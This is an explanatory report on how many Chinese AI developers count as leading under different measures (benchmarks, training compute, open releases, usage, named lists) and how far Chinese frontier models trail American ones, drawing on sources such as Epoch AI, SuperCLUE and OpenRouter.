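# US-China competition in frontier AI: how leading Chinese developers are counted, what drives their number, and what a US slowdown would change

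## The two countries' AI developers and how they came to compete

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Earlier AI programs each did one job, but these models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. American companies have led on most measures since late 2022, when the competition took its current form. Chinese companies have followed some months behind, though one came close to the lead for a few weeks in the summer of 2026.

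Both governments treat AI as a matter of national strength. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. President Xi Jinping has used softer language, calling in July for "a symphony of global cooperation", as Gordon (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. But China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to break through American controls on technology, especially chips, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House committee.

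### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the largest models have a trillion weights or more. Software sets the weights during training by repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong, until errors become rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, divides the work into stages.

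Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples from that collection. For a language model, this mostly means learning to predict the next fragment of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

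Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good work, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Human raters sometimes judge success, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often do so by checking the answer or running tests on the program. Reinforcement learning with these automatic checks helped produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models solve harder problems but need more computing power for each answer.

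Work has shifted towards these later stages. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known American developers. Post-training took about 5% of their combined computing power in early 2024 and should take about 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. These are an outsider's estimates, but the shift matters for any comparison of the two countries. Qian points out that Chinese and American labs pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. They don't share specialised post-training tasks and data to the same extent, and China's industry for supplying these is young.

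All this takes compute, the processing power that developers use to train, study and run models, as well as skilled people, data and money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the resources needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The investment behind the companies is far larger and very unequal. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, planned to put a little over $53 billion into AI across three years, by Chan's figures, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American builders of data centres planned $650 billion for 2026. Those data centres serve many customers besides the model developers, so the gap in spending on frontier models alone is smaller than the gap between these figures. DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese lab, had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according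 to Qian.

Developers can make a good model more cheaply through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common and has many innocent uses. It cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it can quickly spread abilities to developers with less compute.

Training a model produces what is essentially a very large file of weights. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model "closed", or publish it as an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and modify. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source AI, which would also require the training data and code. Few developers publish those too. Once the weights are published, the developer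 cannot recall them, and users can strip out the model's safeguards more easily than they could on a closed service.

Most top American models are closed, and most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but there are exceptions in both countries. OpenAI and Google have both released smaller open-weight models. In November 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

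### The developers

Three American companies lead in frontier AI. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google makes Gemini. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just below, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) have usually trailed these three. In a July comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), both had models within ten points of the top.

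The Chinese field is more mixed. Part of it is made up of large technology groups for which AI is one business among several. Alibaba, an e-commerce company and China's leading cloud provider, makes the Qwen models. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes Hunyuan; Baidu, the search company, makes Ernie; and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. These groups have their own data centres and steady income, so they can maintain whole families of models at once. More recent entrants include the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery platform Meituan, which said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made processors.

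The start-ups have less compute than the technology groups and tend to put their effort into one flagship model. Moonshot AI, whose founder Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, makes the Kimi models and rents the computing power to train them. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua and makes the GLM models. It had $106 million in revenue in 2025, but according to Gordon, its stock market value at times exceeded $127 billion in 2026. MiniMax and StepFun belong to the same generation of start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot and Z.ai, so the start-ups are not fully separate from the technology groups. State bodies have also invested in Z.ai.

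DeepSeek fits neither description. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a computer-driven hedge fund he had started with two classmates, and the fund paid for the research. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that DeepSeek succeeded with little direct state support, if any; China's premier invited Liang to a government symposium only after the lab's work had drawn wide attention. A later fundraising of about 100 billion yuan implies that the company is worth $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The new shareholders include the state-controlled China Mobile and China Telecom, as well as the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. Liang still holds about two-thirds of the company.

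Chinese AI companies' aims can differ from the government's. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to work in factories, hospitals and public services, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work) is not their goal. Some of the companies do want AGI. Alibaba has made it its primary goal, as The Straits Times reported in *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

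### From ChatGPT to December 2026

China has had a national plan for AI since 2017. Two events in late 2022 unsettled its developers. In October the US government introduced export controls that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, and companies hurried to produce their own language models. Many of them started from Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

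That dependence did not last long. DeepSeek released a strong general model, V3, in December 2024, followed by R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. It released R1's weights under a licence that permits almost any use and published a technical report two days later. R1 has 671 billion parameters (essentially, weights) but uses only 37 billion of them for any one fragment of text. This "mixture-of-experts" design greatly reduces the computation needed. DeepSeek did not invent it, but Meinhardt and colleagues consider its version particularly effective. The company also claimed to have trained its models on a very small budget.

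Within days, Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Investors feared that if a small lab in Hangzhou could do this with second-rate hardware, the world might need fewer expensive chips than they had supposed.

Accounts differ on how much R1 proved. Gordon describes DeepSeek's models as a match for their American counterparts. Meinhardt and colleagues are more reserved, and say that users liked the models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, not because they were the best at everything. R1 also came as a surprise partly because many people had not been following DeepSeek. Specialists had followed it for some time, and AI scientists already knew some of its methods. R1 did show that a Chinese lab could build its own reasoning model soon after the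 Americans had, and give it away.

Others did the same over the rest of 2025. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 came out in July. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models, began publishing weights in June. By September Qwen had overtaken Llama, which Chinese labs had once built on, as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

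Chinese developers released stronger models in 2026. In April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came fourth on the Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). DeepSeek previewed its V4 model the same month. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew comparisons with the best American models. On July 16, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57, third in the world behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (about 750,000 words), compared with Anthropic's $50 for Fable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this close for at least another six months, Gordon writes, and chip shares fell again.

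By September, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI released newer models. Chinese companies also kept releasing models, including Tencent's Hunyuan 4, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and a cheaper open-weight model from Baidu, all in November. But in late November the top Chinese model on the index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

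Artificial Analysis changed its tests between Moonshot's scores of 57 and 47, so the drop does not mean that Moonshot's models got worse. It had changed them before, too. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April but only 44 on the version in use when K3 appeared. Scores can be compared only within the same version. Measured that way, the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one grew between July and late November.

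The gap between US and Chinese developers may grow further. Unnamed people close to Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship, and that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad. A US rule of November 19 restricts that access. The Business Times published the Reuters report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

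### Four questions that depend on each other

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing", which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible without stopping. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that the extent of any such restraint would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Amodei runs a company that competes with the Chinese developers, and developers and governments on both sides have an interest in how people see the race. The claim is still worth examining because it depends on the answers to four separate questions.

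Anywhere from three to dozens of Chinese developers count as leading, depending on the test. Measuring a lead requires choosing which developers to measure it against.

The number of leading Chinese developers depends on chips, money, skilled staff and the ability to learn from American models. Chinese labs may slow down when American labs do if they owe much of their progress to what the Americans have already done, but they may carry on and overtake them if they owe it mainly to their own research and hardware.

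People who think it would be worse if Chinese developers led usually argue that authoritarian government would give AI worse values, or that Chinese companies take less care over safety. The value of an American lead depends on how large these differences are, so someone who thinks they are small has little reason to accept extra danger at home to stay ahead.

Whether a US slowdown would give China the lead depends on the first two questions, because at least one Chinese developer would need the means to pass the frontier, not just approach it. How much that possibility should count against slowing down depends on the third question.

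## How a leading Chinese developer is identified and counted

There is no agreed list of China's leading AI developers. Analysts usually count a company as leading if it trains its own models and meets some further standard, which varies. Some analysts look at how capable the models are, and others at how much computation went into training them, what the company has published or how much people use its models. Each standard gives a different list, so a total means little unless readers know which standard was used.

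### Scores and lags

The obvious way to identify leading developers is to give each developer's best model the same tasks and set a minimum score. In November 2026, the Chinese testing project SuperCLUE tested 19 models from around the world on programming as an agent, mathematical reasoning, reading very long texts, following precise instructions and avoiding invented facts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 73.62 points, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model with 61.46, followed by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with 58.95 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with 50.66. Alibaba and Tencent came next among Chinese developers, followed by ByteDance, MiniMax and StepFun, which tied at about 42 points. Xiaomi, Meituan and the speech-technology company iFlytek scored lower.

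Three Chinese developers count as leading if the cutoff is 50 points, and at least eight do if it is 41. The test itself provides no basis for choosing between these cutoffs.

The choice of test also affects which developers are counted. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary, lists no Chinese model in Arena's overall top 20 for the week of November 16. The top 30 included four Chinese models, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which again makes three developers, but with Alibaba in place of DeepSeek. In Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max came ninth and Moonshot's best entry came 17th.

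Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked 11th on Arena's coding list in October. It scored only 15 points above 29th place, and its score, based on about 1,100 votes, had a margin of error of plus or minus 18 points.

A developer's standing can even depend on which version of its model is counted. In mid-September, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had an Artificial Analysis score of 53.4, level with Claude Fable 5.1, but another version of the same model, labelled 0902, scored 45.4. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, lists both scores in its *AI Model Rankings* (2026).

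An analyst can measure a developer by its lag behind American models instead of by a fixed score. The analyst takes the developer's best model, finds when an American model first did as well, and counts the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one scale, gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 points when it came out in November 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8, so Moonshot was a little under seven months behind. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models since 2023 have lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

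A maximum lag, such as six months, keeps its meaning as models improve, unlike a fixed score. But it needs more precision than the measurements offer. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2 Thinking was about two points each way, more than the difference between its score and o3's. In July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the British government's AI Security Institute put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed frontier models, a range that includes the six-month limit.

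Both methods also depend on release dates. SuperCLUE's November entries included Alibaba's September model and a preview of Tencent's Hy4, though both companies released newer models in November. A company with plenty of chips and a strong model still in training can appear to be behind.

### Training compute

Counting by compute means classifying developers by how much computation they used to train a model, rather than by how well the model performs. The usual threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion) over the whole of training. The European Union's AI Act uses this threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

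To find such models, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, including ByteDance. It then searched leaderboards, including two focused on China, for other models whose performance suggested heavy training. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models above the threshold. The Chinese models came from three developers: ByteDance (Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25), Huawei (Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25) and Z.ai (GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus). Epoch AI later added Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, an estimate marked "speculative".

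The compute threshold leaves out DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook stock markets. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Kimi K2 Thinking used about the same. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, released in September 2025, used roughly a third as much compute as the company's much older and weaker GLM-4. A compute threshold can therefore miss developers that have learned to do without large training runs.

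Most developers don't disclose their compute. If they publish a model's size and the amount of training text, outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the active parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text) and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. For models without these figures, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the threshold. Epoch AI lists 22 more models that it thinks fell below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

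Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be very close to the threshold of 10^25 operations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* gives it 104 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.4 × 10^24 operations. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as V3, pretraining took about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A little more text, or the later stages of training, would take K3 over it.

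The threshold also gets easier to meet each year. Epoch AI warns that regulators using a fixed threshold must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

### Open releases

The most detailed public list comes from Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. In the summer of 2025, its writers used their own judgement to rank 19 Chinese labs by the quality and quantity of their contributions to open AI. They stated that this was not a ranking of "raw ability". *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025) updated the ranking in December and extended it to labs outside China.

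| Tier | Summer 2025 | December 2025 (Chinese labs only) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot |
| Close competitors | Moonshot, Z.ai | Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Noteworthy | StepFun, Tencent, RedNote, MiniMax, InternLM/OpenGVLab, Skywork | StepFun, Ant Group, Meituan, Tencent |
| Specialists | No such tier | RedNote, Xiaomi |
| On the rise | ByteDance, OpenBMB, Xiaomi, Baidu | ByteDance, OpenBMB, Baidu, InternLM, OpenGVLab, Skywork |
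| Honourable mentions | Multimodal Art Projection, Alibaba's international commerce arm, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Ant Group, Huawei | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Multimodal Art Projection, Huawei |

The total rose from 19 to 20 because Brand and Lambert split InternLM and OpenGVLab, which have close ties to the same Shanghai laboratory, into two entries. Meituan also joined the list and Alibaba's second team dropped out, which canceled out in the total. Skywork is on both lists of Chinese labs, although Interconnects describes it as Singaporean.

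The December ranking excludes closed models, so OpenAI is listed as a "specialist", two tiers below MiniMax, and Anthropic doesn't appear at all. ByteDance ranks low for the same reason. Brand and Lambert consider it a strong research organisation whose open releases don't yet reflect that strength.

Measured by downloads, China had only one or two leading developers at a time when Meinhardt and colleagues counted "more than a dozen" organisations releasing powerful open models. Alibaba's Qwen dominates the adoption of open models "with a little help from DeepSeek", according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, while Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot had won only limited adoption by the start of 2026. Qwen leads partly because its range includes small models that academics and small businesses can run.

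### Use

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model on its marketplace reads and writes, and each developer's share of requests, so anyone can rank developers by use. Over seven days in the first half of November 2026, six Chinese developers had a model in the top ten by tokens: DeepSeek, Tencent, Z.ai, StepFun, Xiaomi and Moonshot. Only four Chinese developers appeared by name in the ranking by share of requests for the week of November 2. DeepSeek had 31.8%, more than any American company, followed by Z.ai with 7.4%, Alibaba's Qwen with 5.7% and Tencent with 2.3%.

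Tencent's Hy4 ranked second in the world by tokens, yet Tencent's models together received only about one in forty requests. Alibaba had no model in the top ten by tokens but received more than twice Tencent's share of requests. Long programming jobs use many tokens per request, which may explain some of the difference between the two measures.

The leaders also change quickly. MiniMax had the most-used model in one weekly list from OpenRouter early in 2026, and Xiaomi had it in a later one. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* reported that DeepSeek led in one summer week. Tencent led on September 9, but OpenAI had overtaken it six days later. Price strongly affects the rankings, and StepFun came second in the spring with a free version of its model. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), Chinese open-model developers'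 combined share of OpenRouter's use rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than 50% a year later, a far larger increase than the improvement in their models.

OpenRouter cautions that its figures don't cover the whole market or use on developers' own services, and don't measure users or spending. These gaps matter most for ByteDance, which is not among the developers named in OpenRouter's November rankings. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot is making money in China while Tencent and DeepSeek offer theirs for free, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis reported by Mint, an Indian newspaper.

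### Registers and named lists

China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, so another possible method is to count the registrations. This count would be precise, but it would measure permission to operate rather than ability. One company can register several services, a firm that adapts someone else's model can register too, and a lab with no public service need not appear. Mint also reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of "over 1,100 language models" on the Chinese market, which is similarly broad. Mint gives no method for the figure, so it isn't safe to treat it as a count from the official register.

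Other people name the companies they consider important. In August 2026, *Built and Owned*, a study by the corporate-data company WireScreen, named five "independent frontier-model developers": DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Z.ai. It left out Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance because it focused on challengers whose ownership was still changing, though it acknowledges that the companies it left out have frontier models too. WireScreen calls its five the "AI tigers", a name Chinese media and investors had earlier used for six start-ups, including Baichuan and 01.AI but not DeepSeek.

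US government lists reflect American officials' security concerns, which may have little to do with how good a company's language models are. The Commerce Department's Entity List requires a licence for exports to the companies on it, while the Defense Department's Section 1260H list names what it considers Chinese military companies. Of WireScreen's five, only Z.ai was under such a restriction in February 2025. The Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its list in March 2025, and the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu, among others, to its own in June 2026. Some companies, such as SenseTime and Megvii, are listed because of their surveillance work.

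### Companies and models that are hard to classify

Large groups can appear several times in a count. Interconnects listed two Alibaba teams separately in 2025, and Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, has another team that publishes the Ling models. That makes three developers by team and one or two by company. WireScreen also found that Tencent had invested in all of the five start-ups it examined, and Alibaba in three. But a stake doesn't necessarily give an investor control. Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of Moonshot's Chinese operating company, and MiniMax's founder controls that company through extra voting rights. It makes more sense to count teams under the same management as one developer and to count start-ups separately from their investors.

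It is fairer to hold state-backed institutes to the same test as other developers than to exclude them, because state money also reaches the private companies. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's operating company to eighteen government bodies, none of which appears on its direct share register. State funds from Shanghai joined StepFun's January 2026 fundraising. Few of the institutes would pass the test at present. Interconnects associates the Beijing Academy mostly with models that help search software compare texts, and the Shanghai laboratory's later vision models relied on Alibaba's Qwen for language.

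Any count of capable developers should include those with closed models. Moonshot, StepFun and MiniMax all started with closed models, so an early count of only open models would have missed three of the five developers WireScreen counts. Such a count would now also miss Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba has withheld its weights.

Video generators, however good, don't count as frontier models because they aren't general-purpose. ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling are among the best in the world, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out that their training crossed 10^25 operations. There are no standard tests for video models, so Epoch had to rely on user preferences and what it knew of each company's hardware. Excluding Seedance makes little difference to ByteDance, which also has Doubao, but a company whose only outstanding model makes video drops off the list.

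Models built on another firm's weights are harder to count. Skywork used to pretrain its own language models but stopped. Its OR1 reasoning model builds on a DeepSeek model that was itself made from Alibaba's Qwen, so a good score for OR1 is partly DeepSeek's and Alibaba's achievement. American companies do this too. Gordon reports that the programming company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Epoch AI doesn't count such adaptations separately, and doing so would probably be impractical because developers upload so many. By September 2025, 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The sensible requirement is that a developer has pretrained its own model from scratch, though outsiders can't always check this. Interconnects mentions accusations that Huawei reused Qwen models without saying so.

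### Fifteen developers and five rules

The table applies five of these rules to the same fifteen developers, using evidence available in mid-November 2026. A developer passes on capability if it scores at least 50 points on SuperCLUE, and on compute if Epoch AI's estimates, which run to the end of 2025, put any of its models above 10^25 operations. It passes on open releases if it is in Brand and Lambert's top two tiers, on usage if it is in OpenRouter's weekly top ten by tokens, and on the named list if it is one of WireScreen's five. A dash under compute means only that none of Epoch AI's estimates puts the developer above the threshold.

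| Developer | Capability | Compute | Open releases | Use | Named list | Rules passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Moonshot | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Alibaba | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| MiniMax | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | 2 |
| StepFun | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| ByteDance | – | Yes | – | – | – | 1 |
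| Huawei | – | Yes | – | – | – | 1 |
| Tencent | – | – | – | Yes | – | 1 |
| Xiaomi | – | – | – | Yes | – | 1 |
| Ant Group | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Baidu | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Beijing Academy of AI | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| iFlytek | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Meituan | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| **Developers passing** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **5** | |

Only Z.ai passes every rule. ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi each pass just one. Ten of the fifteen developers pass at least one rule, but no more than six pass any given rule.

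Z.ai passes all five rules, but its result is weaker than it looks because it passes the compute rule only through its old GLM-4 models. Moonshot would also pass all five if Kimi K3 crossed the compute threshold, which it may well have done. However, Moonshot would fail the usage rule if usage were measured over thirty days instead of seven.

The choice of measures hurts Alibaba most. It would pass four rules instead of two if capability were judged by a place in Arena's top thirty rather than by SuperCLUE, and use by a named share of OpenRouter's requests rather than by tokens. It would then fail only the rule based on WireScreen's list, which by design includes only independent challengers. DeepSeek would lose its pass on capability under the same change. The table therefore doesn't show that Alibaba is level with StepFun, or that Baidu and Meituan are permanently out of contention. The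 rule on open releases favours companies that publish their models, the rule on use favours those that sell abroad, and the compute estimates were about a year old.

### Why the totals differ so much

Most of the published figures can all be true because they count different things. Bloomberg Intelligence counted three Chinese models among the top 15 on LiveBench, a set of capability tests, in the autumn of 2026. Because this is a count of models, not companies, two of the three could in principle come from one company. DeepSeek's ranked highest of the three, in sixth place, with 81.1 points against 83.4 for Anthropic's. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), reported in August that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese. The two figures are compatible because the best American models are closed, so BOFIT's count excludes them.

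WireScreen lists five independent challengers, and Interconnects lists 19 labs with open releases worth following. The figure of 1,100 includes every language model on the market, regardless of quality. China had more than 6,000 AI companies of all kinds at the end of 2025, according to the state news agency Xinhua, whose figure the state newspaper Global Times repeated. Most of these companies cannot train a frontier model.

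The figure of "dozens" comes from Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, and is the loosest of the serious estimates. Gul describes an American frontier contested by three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a Chinese field where dozens of companies produce competitive models. The essay names fifteen of these Chinese companies. Gul counts a Chinese company if it maintains its own family of models, but an American one only if it is at the frontier. Applying the looser standard to both countries lengthens the American list too. Gul mentions xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and Brand and Lambert's December ranking includes about a dozen American organisations, though not Anthropic.

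The contrast still holds, but it is weaker. Chinese developers come from a wider range of businesses, including a hedge fund, a phone maker and a food-delivery platform, and no Chinese company stays ahead for long. In November, Google, Anthropic and Meta held all of the top ten places overall on Arena. OpenAI was not among them, so which three American companies lead also depends on the test. Gul argues that dispersal makes surprises more likely and China's position sturdier, because the country stays in contention if one or two companies fail. That is plausible, but the SuperCLUE scores suggest a field with a few strong companies and many weaker ones. The best Chinese model scored 61 points and the three developers tied for sixth scored 42, a bigger gap than the one between Kimi and Gemini.

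Some of the surprise at a new leading developer comes from overlooking its earlier models. Gul dates Meituan's entry into the race to June 2026, when its LongCat-2.0 quickly reached OpenRouter's top three. But an earlier LongCat was already among the ten highest-scoring open models on Arena in December 2025, in a table Meinhardt and colleagues published that month.

### Choosing a rule

The best rule for forecasting which developers might reach the frontier is a maximum lag behind it, measured on several general tests and over more than one release. Usage and downloads are weak evidence of this, and whether a company publishes its weights is irrelevant. In November 2026 the main candidates would be Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, because each was among China's top three on SuperCLUE or Arena. ByteDance is also worth watching, because overtaking takes resources as well as a good current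 model. It scored lower than the other four but had crossed the compute threshold by mid-2025 and has its own data centres.

A safety agreement needs a rule that inspectors can check, and leaving out one dangerous developer would do more harm than including several harmless ones. Compute is a useful criterion because it can be measured before a model exists, but a compute threshold alone would have exempted DeepSeek when it made R1. Negotiators should instead cover any developer that exceeds either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. In the table, those developers are Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The same terms would have to cover closed models and state institutes, and the parent company should sign, since otherwise a group could move the work to another team. Developers would also have to report their compute, because outside estimates can be wrong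 by a factor of two or more.

Someone studying the market has good reason to include Xiaomi, Tencent and even firms that only adapt other companies' models, because customers choose among all of them. They should measure use over months rather than a single week, and consider revenue and use of the companies' own apps alongside OpenRouter's figures. Otherwise they would miss ByteDance and might mistake use during a free trial for a lasting market position.

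## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most serious measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other published comparisons give a very different impression, with a gap of about 3% on one test and 18 points on another. One Chinese model ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by September. All of these figures can be accurate, because they depend on which tasks the models do, how hard those tasks are and how analysts turn scores into a gap.

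### From test scores to months

Measuring a lag requires a scale that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can't provide this, because tasks that were hard in 2023 are trivial for a 2026 model, and a 2023 model would score close to zero on the newest tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Software rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, choosing the ratings that best fit all the known scores. Two models that took different benchmarks can still be compared, provided that other models took both benchmarks.

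The idea resembles item response theory, a method for comparing students by their answers to exam questions of varying difficulty. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a version simple enough to write in one line. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When θ and δ are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7.

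Epoch AI converts capability scores into a lag in months. It dates each model by its release and keeps only those that set a new high for their country. It drops the first model from each country because its data start in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the actual frontier. For each day after that, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

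Epoch AI recalculates the lag every day, so each day without a better Chinese model adds a day to it. The lag grew this way for much of late 2025. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 in July, and the next flagships from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored between 144.6 and 145.3. The best Chinese score hardly moved from July to December, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154.

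American progress also comes in steps, so the measured gap depends on which end of a step an analyst counts from. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and no American model beat it by more than a point until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in mid-November. If a Chinese model had scored exactly 150 in April 2026, it would have been eight months behind GPT-5, but only five months behind by Epoch AI's method, which counts from the end of the step.

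### The main measurements

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The longest lag was 14 months, from the release of the original GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first beat it in May 2024. Epoch's data run to December 2025 and show no Chinese model passing OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025.

In a newer comparison by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the top American ones are closed. It is inexact because the best open-weight model could be American.

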